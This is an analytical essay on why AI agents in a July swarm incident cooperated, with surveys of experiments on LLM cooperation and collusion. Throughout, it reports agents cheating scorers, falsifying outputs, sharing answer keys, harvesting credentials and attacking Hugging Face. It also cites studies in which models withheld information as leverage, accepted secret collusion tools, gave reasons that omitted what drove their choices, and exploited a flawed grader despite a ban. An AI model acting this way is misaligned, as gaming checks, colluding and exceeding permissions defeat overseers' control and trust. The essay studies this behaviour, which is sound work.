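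The main objection to this view is that one player's choice doesn't cause the other's. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes an agent playing against a perfect psychological twin. If the agent follows causal decision theory, which judges an action only by what it causes, it reasons that it can't affect its twin's choice and so should defect. The twin reasons the same way, and each gets $1,000, when each would have got $1,000,000 if both had cooperated. Evidential decision theory recommends cooperating, because the agent's choice is also evidence of what its twin will choose. Functional decision theory, the paper's own proposal, also recommends cooperating, because it treats both choices as the output of one decision procedure.

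A causal decision theorist can accept that twins who cooperate end up richer than twins who defect, and still hold that each cooperator would have earned more by defecting, given what the other did. Philosophers have not settled this dispute between causal and evidential decision theory. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) argue in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that evidential reasoning is rational for AI agents that are part of the world they predict, because such an agent's deliberation is evidence about what similar agents will do.

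But to explain what happened in July, the argument only has to have convinced the agents. Kundu and colleagues cite an Anthropic evaluation in which more capable models tended to be more favourable towards evidential decision theory.

Copies also don't have to be exact for cooperation to be the better choice. Suppose that, with probability s, the other player makes the same choice because it reasons the same way, and that it otherwise defects. Cooperating then earns 2s on average and defecting earns 1, so cooperating is better if s is above one half. If the other player's cooperation is worth 3 points more, cooperating earns 5s on average and the threshold falls to one fifth.

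### How well the argument fits the July agents

The score-seeking explanation couldn't account for why any particular agent would volunteer for a dangerous experiment when it could leave the job to another agent. The copy argument might. An agent that expects its peers to reason as it does can't rely on them to volunteer in its place, because if it refuses, they will probably refuse too.

But the argument works best when the players are in the same position. Armstrong (2011) points out in *Anthropic decision theory* that superrational cooperation breaks down when agents are not identical or don't know that they are. Agents in different positions can disagree about who should get most of the benefit, so they have to negotiate.

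The July agents had different tasks, budgets and histories. Suppose 100 agents each have a 2% chance of passing. If 10 of them give up their chance in order to run experiments, the other 90 improve theirs to 5%. Before an agent knows whether it will be one of the 10, it should favour this plan, because its average chance rises from 2% to 0.9 × 5% = 4.5%. But once it knows that it is one of the 10, volunteering leaves it with no chance, while refusing leaves it with 2%, even if the other nine also refuse and the experiments never happen.

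A selfish agent using evidential reasoning would therefore back out. It would go ahead only if it stuck to the rule it would have chosen before it knew its position. The same problem arises with the trip-wires, because an agent about to submit had already received any help it would get from other agents' trip-wires.

The agents' choices also varied more than one would expect from the argument. EARLY[big] agreed to a sacrifice, while 49903 backed out of one. Their situations differed, so they may still have reasoned the same way, but sharing a model was not enough to make one agent's decision a good guide to another's.

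The agents' published reasoning also doesn't follow the copy argument. EARLY[big], 49903 and KAM1196A gave other reasons for their choices, and none mentioned that agents like it would probably make the same choice.

### Agents without a firm boundary

One commentator on the incident argues that decision theory is the wrong way to explain the agents' behaviour, because it assumes separate agents with their own interests. Developers train a model, and an agent is one use of that model. When an agent succeeds, training strengthens the model's tendency to produce text that forms part of successful work. This doesn't require the model to learn a sharp difference between itself and others. If it reads a message from another instance that doesn't conflict with its task, it may treat the message as part of its own work. On this view, the July collective was closer to one fragmented agent than to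 1,200 separate ones.

The message board may have made the boundary harder to maintain. When a container reset wiped an agent's recent memory, its earlier posts stayed on the board among everyone else's, and the agent might have used both in much the same way.

*When Models Identify as a Swarm* offers a less extreme version, in which agents can have a sense of self but the boundaries of that self can shift. It relies on *The Artificial Self*, a 2026 paper by Douglas and colleagues, which found that a model may identify with its weights, a single running instance, a persona or a whole model family. What the model identifies with can change when it talks to a user who holds a particular theory of AI identity, even if the conversation is about something else, and this change affects what the model does.

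The essay suggests that a swarm identity could have spread through the board. An agent would read messages that treated it as a member of a collective and begin to write in the same way, which would influence the next agent. Agents that saw themselves as part of a collective might be more willing to accept assignments, imitate their peers and put the group first. The mechanism is plausible, but the essay presents it as a hypothesis. It raises the questions of whether the agents' language became more collective over time and whether the agents that used such language also deferred more to the group.

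Two agents can also share an identity in one sense without being a single party. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) argues that two systems can realise the same "functional self" and still be separate candidates for moral concern. Similarly, two instances could have identical characters but separate interests.

### What the agents meant by "we" and "swarm"

The agents often used "we" for a single agent, though their constant use of the word can make their reasoning sound like a group's. One wrote "We've found other agents!", where "we" excluded the agents it had found. Another wondered why there were "messages specifically to us". When DUPB asked for help with falsifying outputs, it used both "I" and "our" to describe its own position. EARLY[big] wrote that a sacrifice would help the "team" but forfeit "our chance", using "our" for itself and separating its own interests from the team's.

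Sometimes the word "we" did refer to the group. A message on the earlier board began "WE-ALL-SEEK" and then named the information the agents wanted. Even this shows only that they had a common aim.

The word "swarm" is better evidence of how agents saw the group, since it can't refer to an agent working alone. One excerpt from OpenAI's presentation at the Black Hat security conference, quoted in the essay, includes the remark "The task environment seems swarm". In another, an agent that had just gained control of a remote machine planned to announce it and wrote "Exposing creds to swarm". These agents recognised a group, but someone can share a discovery with a team and still see themselves as separate from its other members. Other agents wrote about "peers" or "other agents" instead.

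Agents with the same task called each other "exact duplicates", and Wijk and colleagues use the phrase in the same way. When PHASEONE[big] arrived, the board's founder wrote, "New exact duplicate PhaseOne[big]! We should respond with notes, collaborate." Because the phrase refers to a shared task, this message doesn't necessarily show that the founder recognised a copy of itself. PHASEONE[big] also chose its name partly to distinguish itself from the founder.

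The strongest version of the shared-identity account, in which agents did not distinguish themselves from one another at all, is hard to reconcile with their behaviour. Agents claimed ownership of resources and offered credit for one another's work, and some called their help a "sacrifice". If they had not distinguished their own success from their peers', they would have had nothing to sacrifice. A weaker version, in which belonging to the group made an agent care more about other agents' success, remains possible.

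### Do models cooperate more with themselves?

Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, tested how models behave when they believe they are playing against themselves. They used a public-goods game, in which each player receives 10 points per round and chooses how many to put into a common pool. The experimenters multiply the pool by 1.6 and split it equally between the players. With two players, each point contributed returns only 0.8 to the contributor, so a selfish player facing an independent opponent should contribute nothing. If the opponent always makes the same choice as the player, each point the player contributes returns 1.6.

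Long and Teplica paired GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick with Qwen3, for games of 20 rounds. They told each model that it was playing against either "another AI agent" or, falsely, itself. They also instructed models to prioritise collective welfare or their own payoff, or gave them only the rules. For games in which both players had the same instructions, the table shows how the average contribution changed, in points per round, when models were told they were playing against themselves.

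| Model | Both collective | Both neutral | Both selfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.3 | +0.5 | +3.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.4 | +0.5 | +3.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.1 | +0.2 | +2.0 |
| Qwen3 | −2.8 | +0.1 | +2.6 |

The right-hand column matches what the copy argument predicts for selfish players. The left-hand column is a problem for both explanations, because models instructed to care about everyone contributed less when they thought they were playing against themselves. Long and Teplica suggest that these models may have been wary of defection.

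The pattern also weakened when Long and Teplica reworded the instructions, stopped asking for reasoning and stopped reminding models who their opponent was. Most of the differences shrank to less than a point, and some changed direction. In a third study, each model actually played against three other instances of itself. Telling the models this raised contributions in several cases, by up to about 2.5 points for Sonnet 4 with collective instructions and for Qwen3 with selfish ones, but made no significant difference for GPT-4o.

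The commentator who proposed the fragmented-agent view cites this paper as evidence that models don't cooperate more with their own instances, although its results are mixed. The commentator also ran a small public-goods study on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the July attack, and reported a similar result, with Sol differing only slightly from GPT-4.1-nano, an older and smaller model. The account omits the contribution figures and the number of games, so it is weak evidence against the copy argument.

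Kundu and colleagues tested the argument more directly in single-round Prisoner's Dilemmas. They told nine models how similar the other player's decision-making was to their own, from 0% to 100%, and collected ten responses at each level. When told nothing about similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected essentially every time. Six of the nine went from always defecting at 0% similarity to always cooperating at 100%, and they mostly reasoned about their own payoff and rarely about total welfare.

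GPT 5.4 mini defected even at 100% similarity, reasoning that both players would think alike and therefore both defect. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% similarity, then returned to defecting as the score approached 100%. Some models also cooperated when the similarity score came from comparing random coin tosses, which suggests that the word "similar" itself accounted for some of the cooperation.

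In *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, Cuhel, Za and Panos analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven models to separate the effects of similarity and identity. The models cooperated as much with a stranger as with a copy when the other player's choices were correlated with their own. In these games, the apparent favouritism towards copies came from expecting them to make the same choice. This supports the copy argument over the shared-identity account.

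### From short games to a long task

Games like these have little bearing on most of the July cooperation. Players lose points every time they contribute to a common pool, whereas an agent usually lost almost nothing by posting a finished tool to the board. Pooling research on a shared obstacle also made sense whether or not the agents were copies. The games are more relevant to the self-risking experiments, where an agent could lose its own pass.

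Even there, the results may not carry over to a group of 1,200. Kundu and colleagues also tried a three-player public-goods game, in which cooperating should still be the better choice when similarity is above 50%. Of the five models they tested, only Gemini 3 Flash cooperated at high rates. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 never cooperated more than 42% of the time, and Claude Haiku 4.5 stopped cooperating altogether.

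However, the July agents had days to read one another's messages, make promises and settle into roles. If a model's sense of identity changes with context, a game in which one line identifies the opponent might not reveal an attachment that develops over thousands of messages. Agents that could read one another's reasoning might also have overestimated how alike they were. Kundu and colleagues found that models shown another model's answers and explanations generally judged it to be very similar to themselves, even when the two often answered the same questions differently.

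Being copies could also have helped the agents work together even if it didn't affect how much they cared about one another. Wijk and colleagues noticed that agents often understood messages that seemed far too brief to make sense on their own. They suggest that instances of the same or similar models, working on similar tasks, may have had enough in common to infer what the messages left out.

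## Which observations would tell the explanations apart

Each explanation fits part of the July record, and several often fit the same act, as with the agent that shared an answer key.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, describe the general problem in terms of desires, beliefs and actions. Anyone who knows two of these can reasonably guess the third. Most animals want food and safety, so people who study them can usually assume the desires and work out the beliefs from the actions. With a language model, researchers are often unsure of both the desires and the beliefs, so many combinations of the two fit the same actions.

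*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves that the problem remains even when the goal is known. In its example, a medical AI aims for the best average result and has learned exactly how well two treatments work. Its patients then start taking a second drug that fixes their blood pressure. Two theories of the disease fit everything the AI has seen equally well. Under one, treatment A now succeeds for 80% of patients and treatment B for 20%. Under the other, A succeeds for 40% and B for 80%. Someone who has watched the AI at work can't tell which theory it uses, so they can't predict which treatment it will choose. The paper also shows that past behaviour can sometimes rule out particular choices.

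Motives are easier to infer under favourable conditions. In *Behavioral Inference at Scale* (2025), researchers gave AI agents fixed motivations, such as wealth, and inferred them from behaviour with 98 to 100% accuracy. Those agents kept the same profile over thousands of decisions, whereas the July agents had no assigned profile and their situation changed by the hour. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) cites an argument by Rajcic and Søgaard that inferring goals from behaviour works poorly when goals are coarse or several agents interact. Both conditions were present on the board.

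A better approach is to change one thing and see whether the behaviour changes. Smith and colleagues give the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needs the toilet, then plays in the garden. It may have learned only that whining opens doors, or it may be trying to mislead its owner. If it keeps whining at an owner who is obviously sceptical, the simpler explanation becomes more likely.

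### A simple model of when an agent helps

Suppose an agent can help its peers by giving up some of its own chance of passing. In a simple model, it helps when

g + w × B + r + k > c

| Term | Meaning | Explanation that relies on it |
|---|---|---|
| c | The chance of passing that the helper gives up | All of them |
| g | The helper's own expected gain from the group's progress | Pursuing a pass |
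| r | The value of the help it expects in return | Trading help |
| B | The gain to its peers, added up over all of them | Group reward, shared identity |
| w | How much it values a peer's chance of passing, relative to its own | Group reward, shared identity |
| k | The chance of passing it would give up just because another agent told it to | Deference |

The copy argument has no separate term, because an agent that accepts it counts the help it expects from like-minded copies as part of g.

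When an experiment can't benefit the helper, and the helper can expect no later favour and has no instruction to help, g, r and k are all zero. If such an experiment raises the chances of 300 peers by 0.1 percentage points each, B is 30 points, and the agent helps only if w is greater than c/30.

| Chance of passing given up | w must be greater than |
|---|---|
| 0 points | 0 |
| 2 points | 0.07 |
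| 10 points | 0.33 |
| 30 points | 1 |
| 50 points | 1.67 |

An agent with w = 1 cares as much about a peer's pass as about its own. Giving up a 2% chance of passing requires only about a fifteenth of that concern, so the sacrifice is weak evidence of altruism. Even a small g, r or k would remove the need for any concern. Most of the known volunteers in July were in this position.

Treating a refusal as proof of selfishness would be the opposite mistake. In the bottom row, an agent that valued every peer as highly as itself would still refuse to give up a 50% chance for this experiment, because doing so would leave the group as a whole worse off.

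Refusals can still be more informative than acceptances. If none of the terms is negative, an agent that refuses has a w of at most c/B, whatever its other motives. An acceptance sets a minimum for w only if the other motives are absent. When agent 49903 deleted its trip-wire, it estimated the risk at perhaps 20 points or more. If the risk was exactly 20 points and the agent expected the benefit in the example, its w was at most 0.67.

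But nobody knows what benefit 49903 expected, and that expectation matters as much as w. The recruiter who pressed KAM1196A said the experiment would save "hundreds". If an agent took this to mean 300 extra passes, it would give up a 50% chance of its own pass as long as w was greater than about 0.002. An almost entirely selfish agent could therefore make a large sacrifice because it believed an exaggeration. A very altruistic agent that expected only 0.1 points per peer would refuse.

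False beliefs affected what agents on the board did. According to Wijk and colleagues, an agent called ARC23991NEW saw a pattern in the timing of container resets and warned others that a new wave of resets was coming. One of them, URI23816B, was preparing its trip-wire. The warning persuaded agents to speed up their plans, but the wave didn't arrive when predicted. Anyone who saw only the hurry might have attributed it to enthusiasm for the group's work.

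An experimenter could measure w by offering the same agent sacrifices of different sizes while keeping the benefit fixed. If the benefit B is 30 points, an agent with w = 0.1 stops helping when the sacrifice passes 3 points, and one with w = 0.5 stops at 15. Only sacrifices between 3 and 15 points would tell the two agents apart, because both would accept anything smaller and refuse anything larger.

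Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, varied how much monitoring a model had to give up to help another agent. They asked Claude Opus 4.8 to monitor conversations between agents, and told it how many other conversations would go unreviewed if it stepped in to stop one agent abusing another. This number affected the model's decisions in three of the six conversations. In those three, the model always stepped in when the number was below three, and did so less often as the number rose towards 200.

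### What each explanation predicts

We cannot identify a motive just by measuring its strength. The table shows how the amount of help agents give to their own disadvantage should change if each explanation alone accounted for the behaviour and everything else stayed the same.

| What changes | Passing its own test | Trading help | Group reward | Deference | Copy argument | Shared identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
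| The helper has more to lose | Less | Less | Less | Same | Less | Less |
| Helper and partner will not meet again | Same | Less | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Peers gain more, but the helper doesn't | Same | Same | More | Same | Same | More |
| A recruiter tells the agent to help | Same | Same | Same | More | Same | Same |
| The partner is a different model, not a copy | Same | Same | Same | Same | Less | Less |
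| The helper's own score stops counting | Less | Less | More | Same | Less | More |
| The help is honest work instead of cheating | Same | Same | Same | Same | Same | Same |

These predictions are for pure cases. A real agent may obey instructions only if doing so doesn't require giving up too much, and a habit learned in teams of identical copies may not extend to other models. An agent with several motives should respond to several of the changes, and the size of each response would indicate how much each motive matters.

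Varying four things is enough to tell the explanations apart, because each explanation predicts a different pattern of help across them: whether the partners will meet again, how much the peers gain, whether a recruiter is present, and which model the partner is. Varying how much the helper stands to lose does little to separate the explanations, because almost all of them predict less help as that loss grows.

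To test for trade, an experimenter could tell an agent that its partner is about to stop running, and hide the exchange from everyone else so that the agent can't earn a reputation by helping. This is a better test than using a helper that is itself about to stop. In July, agents near the end of their runs had no future favours to collect, but they also tended to have little left to lose, so the effects of the two conditions can't be separated from the record.

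Poisoned agents come close to showing whether an agent keeps helping when its own score no longer counts, but some of them still hoped to pass. In a cleaner test, the experimenters would tell an agent that they will discard its result but count everyone else's. An agent that had been helping only to pass would then have no reason to continue.

All six explanations make the same prediction about honest work, as long as everyone gains and loses as much from it as from the cheating, so testing honest work wouldn't tell them apart. But if agents helped each other cheat and didn't help each other with honest work, the behaviour would look like a learned habit of attacking scorers, and none of the explanations would be enough on its own.

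The July agents helped each other with the intended tasks. An agent called 9180 asked LIBRAW42535 for an attack that might work on 9180's target. LIBRAW42535 replied that its attack was for different software, but offered to review 9180's work if 9180 sent the details. In a paraphrased excerpt, another agent decided to help a peer partly "for the intellectual value". This was not fully honest, because the agents weren't supposed to communicate, but it suggests that they helped each other with more than fooling the scorer.

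### Group benefit or instructions

One participant in the online debate proposed a way to tell whether a group reward or deference explains an agent's willingness to sacrifice its score. If training had rewarded the whole team, that willingness should depend on the agent's own estimate of how much the group would gain, whereas if training had taught it to follow instructions, it should depend on whether another agent told it to make the sacrifice, and how forcefully. The participant saw signs of both in July, since agents set up the first trip-wires unprompted but made many later sacrifices at a recruiter's request.

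The July record can't tell the explanations apart because the recruiters changed several things at once. They chose agents with small budgets, which meant less would be lost. They also described how valuable the information would be, which raised the expected benefit, and they gave orders. The message to KAM1196A combined all three with an appeal to its earlier promise.

An experimenter could separate these explanations by varying three parts of the message: the claim that the agent had nothing to lose, the claim that hundreds would benefit, and the order to go ahead. Including or omitting each part gives eight versions, and each version would go to a separate, large group of agents in the same position. If the order changed the agents' behaviour even when the message gave no reason for it, that would be evidence of deference. If the claim about hundreds changed their behaviour without an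 order, that would point to concern for the group.

The neutral versions would need care because an agent might treat "this experiment would help 300 agents" as an instruction, even if the message didn't ask for anything. The agent might also see an order as evidence that the coordinator knows the experiment is worthwhile. To rule this out, the experimenter could show the agent that it already has all the information the coordinator has.

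### Caring about the group or sticking to a plan

The copy argument is harder to separate from concern for the group, because a selfish agent can also make sacrifices if it sticks to a plan it would have chosen before knowing its own position. The essay *self sacrifice in an ai agent swarm is individually rational* argues that sticking to such a plan would be enough to explain the trip-wires without altruism.

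The essay's author argued that reinforcement learning would favour agents that keep to such plans. A commenter objected that many forms of reinforcement learning produce agents that judge an action only by what it causes, and that such agents would back out of the plans. The author accepted that this undermined the prediction and now finds the sacrifices "a bit mysterious". Other commenters pointed out that the agents had no way to bind themselves to a plan.

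The author suggested a test in the comments. An outsider posts on the board that they will roll a die. The outsider promises that if it doesn't land on six, they will predict whether the swarm would have mined Bitcoin for them after a six. If they predict that it would have, they will defeat the scorer for the agents. The outsider then announces that the die landed on six, so they will do nothing.

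Mining Bitcoin at this point can't help anyone in the swarm, so agents that care about their peers but judge actions only by what they cause should refuse. But agents that follow the policy they would have chosen before the roll should mine, because that policy gave the swarm a five in six chance of getting past the scorer.

The test has two weaknesses. Agents that are used to obeying messages might mine the Bitcoin just because someone asked, so the experimenter would also need to make the same request without the bargain. And a refusal might only mean that the agents didn't believe the outsider could predict what they would do.

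### What agents write about their reasons

These tests are needed because agents don't reliably write down why they acted, and even detailed reasoning can leave the motive unclear. JAN183411, which became one of the coordinators of the attack on Hugging Face, reasoned that it might find other agents' logs for its own task. It added that the logs might contain new ideas even if the attempts they recorded had failed, and that it had a large budget and "can help broader ecosystem". The agent had considered both its own task and the needs of others, but we can't tell from this passage whether it would have gone ahead for either reason alone.

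Cassel and colleagues found a clear case in which a model's stated reasons left out something that affected its behaviour. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 the chance to share resources with another agent, and independently varied the agent's actual model and the model they told Claude it was. The label had a significant effect on sharing, but the actual model did not. Claude shared with GPT-5.5 51% of the time when they labelled it as Opus 4.8, but shared with a real copy of Opus 4.8 only 15% of the time when they labelled it as GPT-5.5.

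Claude rarely mentioned its partner's label when it justified its choices. In 76% of sessions with a partner labelled as Claude, it said it was sharing to maximise efficiency. When it kept the resources instead of sharing them with partners labelled as other models, it said in 87% of sessions that it had to focus on its own task. Each reason sounds sensible on its own, so the favouritism is visible only when the two are compared. Summaries of Claude's private reasoning sometimes mentioned the partner's identity, but the researchers couldn't see the full reasoning.

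The published excerpts of the July evidence contain no instance of an agent reasoning that its copies would choose as it did. If the partner's identity can change a model's behaviour without appearing in the model's explanation, the absence of such reasoning is only weak evidence against the copy argument. Agents also seldom mentioned getting anything back, which is likewise weak evidence against trade.

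In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) propose judging an explanation by whether it helps predict what a model will do after someone edits its prompt. In one example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When an AI investigator renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the error in only 1 of 30. It had apparently relied on the names instead of doing the arithmetic.

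Karvonen and colleagues' automated investigators run 5 to 15 such experiments on each behaviour and then write an explanation. The researchers warn that these explanations are often compelling but that many are probably partly wrong or miss an important cause, so they rely on the measured effects of the edits. They also gave AI predictors three kinds of tool for reading a model's internal activity, but none helped the predictors judge which edits would change the model's behaviour.

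An investigator could apply the same method to the excerpts from July. If an agent wrote that it was running an experiment because the team had asked, the investigator would restart it from just before the decision, with the request removed, and see how often it still ran the experiment. This would take much more work than editing a short prompt, because the investigator would have to restore days of context and the state of a shared board. It would also require access to the main July model, which OpenAI has locked away.

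Written reasoning is better evidence of what an agent believed than of its motive. For example, some agents wrote that they would not see the results of their trip-wires, so a mistaken expectation of using the information probably doesn't explain why they helped. This doesn't reveal their motive directly, but it rules out some combinations of belief and desire that would otherwise fit.

### Whether it makes sense to talk about motives

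Some critics, including the computer scientist Cal Newport, think the whole discussion misdescribes what language models do. In *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, Newport describes an agent as a fairly simple program that repeatedly prompts a language model for the next step and then carries it out. He argues that a model's written reasoning may have nothing to do with how it reached its answer. He thinks the July model was more likely justifying its outputs after the fact, using familiar science fiction ideas from its training data. He also thinks an agent that runs for a long time will almost certainly drift towards a garbled version of its original goal.

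The mathematician Ann Dooms makes a related objection in an article published by the Vrije Universiteit Brussel. She attributes the agents' behaviour to a system with flawed scoring that failed to detect what they were doing, not to malicious intentions. In her view, treating the models as characters in a story protects OpenAI from scrutiny of its technical mistakes.

The tests described above depend on what agents do, not on the written reasoning that Newport rightly distrusts. The evidence from Cassel and colleagues supports his distrust. His account can be tested the same way. If the agents were drifting at random, their willingness to help should not depend on how much they would lose by helping or how much their peers would gain. If they were following science-fiction stories, they should become less cooperative when an experimenter rewrites the board's messages in dull, technical language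 and removes words such as "swarm" and "sacrifice".

Newport also corrected his initial description of agent swarms as a way for one program to divide up its own work. On 1 September 2026 he added that OpenAI had run many hundreds of independent loops. The July agents' help needs explaining because they had separate tasks and separate scores, whereas parts of one program would be expected to help each other with the same job.

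Dooms's account explains why agents might cheat when scoring is poor, but not why an agent would lower its own chance of a good score to get information for others. A bad scoring system in training could have produced that habit, but finding out would require the same comparisons between group rewards, instructions and the other possible causes. OpenAI can be fully responsible for the incident whether or not anyone describes its agents as having goals.

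A reader replied to Newport that talking about goals and beliefs is useful because it helps predict behaviour. If the agents hadn't "believed" that the scorer would check how they got their flags, they probably wouldn't have done much of what they did. Smith and colleagues defend a similar view, that a system has a belief to the extent that treating it as having that belief predicts its behaviour. On this view, we can say that an agent "wants" to help its peers without deciding whether it feels anything. We mean that it will help in a certain range of situations and stop in others.

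This reply assumes that the agent's dispositions are reasonably stable, which may be false. Smith and colleagues warn that a model's beliefs depend on context much more than an animal's do, and that a model may respond to a description of a situation by playing a role. Telling an agent that its score doesn't count might change its belief about the score, or it might lead the agent to act out how an agent with no score would behave. Højmark and colleagues reduced this problem by training beliefs into the model instead of putting them in the prompt, but researchers still have to check that the model has adopted them.

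Experimenters can measure how stable a motive is by repeating each comparison with different wording, roles and tasks. Cassel and colleagues found that Claude's treatment of other models depended on how they described its role and how prominent they made the issue of welfare, and they suggest that its concern may not be deeply internalised. If the July agents were similar, experimenters could use a motive found in one setting to predict the agents' behaviour in closely related settings, but not in a new swarm with different instructions.

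## What controlled experiments on groups of agents have found

Most of the tests just described have not been run, at least on a swarm as large as the one in July. But researchers have experimented on smaller groups of agents, controlling the incentives, the instructions or the means of communication. The results help show whether agents cooperate by default or only with certain training and certain descriptions of the task.

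### Helping when it costs nothing

Cooperation should be easiest when agents lose nothing by helping and are told to help. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) describes a game with these conditions for groups of ten agents, all running the same model. The game has 100 pieces of information, and each agent starts with a different set. An agent always has two tasks, each requiring four particular pieces, and earns $10,000 of game money for each task it submits. A public directory lists who holds each piece.

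On its turn, an agent can request pieces, send pieces and submit finished tasks as often as it likes. An agent that sends a piece also keeps it, so it loses nothing by sharing. Every agent has instructions to maximise the whole system's revenue and to cooperate with the others.

The best policy is to request everything you need, send everything others request, and submit tasks as soon as they are ready. Each task then takes two rounds, so over 20 rounds the group should finish about 10 × 2 × 20/2 = 200 tasks. A simple program that followed this policy averaged 204, slightly more because pieces spread through the group as the game went on.

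In the simple model of helping from the previous section, c is zero here. Any concern for the group, or any tendency to follow the instructions, should therefore be enough to make an agent share. A purely selfish agent would have no reason to share or to refuse.

Yadav and colleagues ran each of eight models five times. Gemini 2.5 Pro achieved 79% of the maximum and GPT-4.1 mini only 6%. OpenAI's o3 reached 17%, although the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. Performance had almost no correlation with general ability, as measured by a public ranking of chatbots, but eight models are too few to rule out a moderate correlation.

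A group can do badly because its members withhold information or because they play badly. To separate these causes, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. In one version, software requested every missing piece of information for the agents, and the agents decided whether to send what others had requested. In another, software answered every request truthfully, and the agents only had to ask for the right pieces and submit their tasks. The table gives the results as percentages of the maximum.

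| Model | Normal game | Requests automated | Answers automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 | 71 | 76 |
| GPT-5 mini | 39 | 19 | 95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31 | 86 | 26 |
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6 | 30 | 14 |

o3 played almost perfectly when software did the sharing, and very badly when the sharing was up to the agents. Its private reasoning suggests that this was deliberate. About 39% of its recorded thoughts contained explicit plans to withhold information or use it as leverage, compared with none for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. One o3 agent called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip".

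Yadav and colleagues draw the same conclusion about o3-mini, but the evidence is weaker. In the normal game, o3-mini answered 95% of requests. Its result fell from 50% to 17% when software began making requests. A model that was only withholding information shouldn't do so much worse when its agents receive more requests. The number of automatic requests may have overwhelmed it.

Small changes to the game raised output substantially. When Yadav and colleagues paid agents $1,000 for each piece they shared, o3's output almost tripled, to about half of the maximum. When they instead spelled out the best policy in three steps, o3's output rose by 83%. GPT-5 mini's output rose more with the explicit policy (99%) than with the payment (75%), so it may not have taken a general instruction to cooperate to mean answering every request.

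o3's behaviour resembles the trading explanation of the July events, with the opposite result. It looked for something in return where nobody needed to trade, and this made the group less productive. The July agents mostly gave their discoveries away, so their generosity isn't something that every capable model shows, or even every OpenAI model. The ten agents in each game were also instances of one model, which was evidently not enough to make them treat the group's success as their own.

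The game can't show whether any of these models would make a sacrifice, because sharing never required one. All eight models are also from 2025 or earlier and much weaker than current ones.

### Accepting a secret advantage

Agents in a swarm may also cooperate against someone. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) tested whether a model would accept an offer to do this. They used two four-player games. In Liar's Bar, players bluff about the cards they put down, and a failed challenge or an exposed bluff brings a player closer to elimination. In Cleanup, players collect apples, which stop growing unless someone cleans a polluted river.

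Zeng and Rudzicz offered a player either a private channel to one other player or secret hints on how two players could favour each other. They told the player that the tool was secret and unfair to everyone else. If the player accepted, it chose a partner, and the tool worked only if the partner also agreed. Refusing carried no penalty.

Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time. Each of the four smallest accepted all 500 offers of each tool. Only Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused every time.

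The ten models that accepted the unfair tools also accepted 95 to 100% of offers of fair tools that were open to every player, so they may accept almost any tool that comes with a plausible description. If so, accepting the unfair tools would not mean that they wanted to collude, but it would still be dangerous, since a warning about unfairness didn't stop them.

When Zeng and Rudzicz removed the instruction to maximise survival and points, two models accepted the secret hints less often. GPT-4.1's acceptance rate fell from 100% to 14%, and DeepSeek-R1's fell to 24%. But GPT-4.1 still accepted the private channel every time, and the eight open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) behaved as before.

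The two models that refused were sensitive to wording. Zeng and Rudzicz offered them the same secret tools in neutral language that did not mention the unfairness.

| Acceptance rate | Qwen2.5-72B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Private channel, described as unfair | 0% | 0% |
| Private channel, neutral description | 58% | 100% |
| Secret hints, described as unfair | 0% | 0% |
| Secret hints, neutral description | 90% | 49% |
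| Fair tools for everyone | 100% | 0% |

Qwen's refusals seem to have been about unfairness, because it accepted the fair tools. Claude's are harder to interpret, because it also turned down tools that gave nobody an advantage. Four newer models also accepted the neutrally worded tools, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the July attack. A test that offers a model an openly unfair deal can therefore greatly understate the model's willingness to collude.

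The choice of partners suggests that agents don't need to be copies of each other to form an alliance. When Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted the hints, it chose GPT-4.1 as its partner 99% of the time, and nearly all of those alliances went ahead. Claude refused every invitation, which prevented most of the collusion because other models kept choosing it. GPT-4.1 usually chose Claude, so only 3% of the hint offers it received led to an alliance.

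Zeng and Rudzicz also had four small open-weight models keep playing with the tools. Allied players coordinated against the rest and created a lasting gap in scores. But the hints for Liar's Bar included an instruction not to challenge allies, so players that held back from doing so may have been following the hints rather than devising a joint strategy.

### Cheating in a shared workspace

A Google DeepMind experiment came closer to the conditions of July, with 100 agents, a hard set of problems and several ways to communicate. The researchers meant to study collaboration, not cheating. *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) and The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describe what happened.

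The agents all ran Gemini 3.1 Pro and had to prove 71 mathematical statements in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. They could post on a public board, send each other private messages and read a shared library, where the system automatically added every proof the grader accepted. Their instructions prohibited any attempt to get around the grader and warned that the researchers would detect it and give no credit, but only the grader enforced this rule.

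In about an hour, the agents solved 37 of the problems. Then one called prover-theta discovered a flaw that made the grader accept false proofs. Over the next 27 minutes, the agents "solved" the remaining 34. The researchers sorted the agents into four groups by how they responded.

| Group | Share of agents | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9% | Ignored the rule and used the flaw |
| Converts | 5% | Hesitated or refused, then used the flaw |
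| Whistleblowers | 24% | Refused to cheat and objected |
| Unaware | 62% | Never noticed the cheating |

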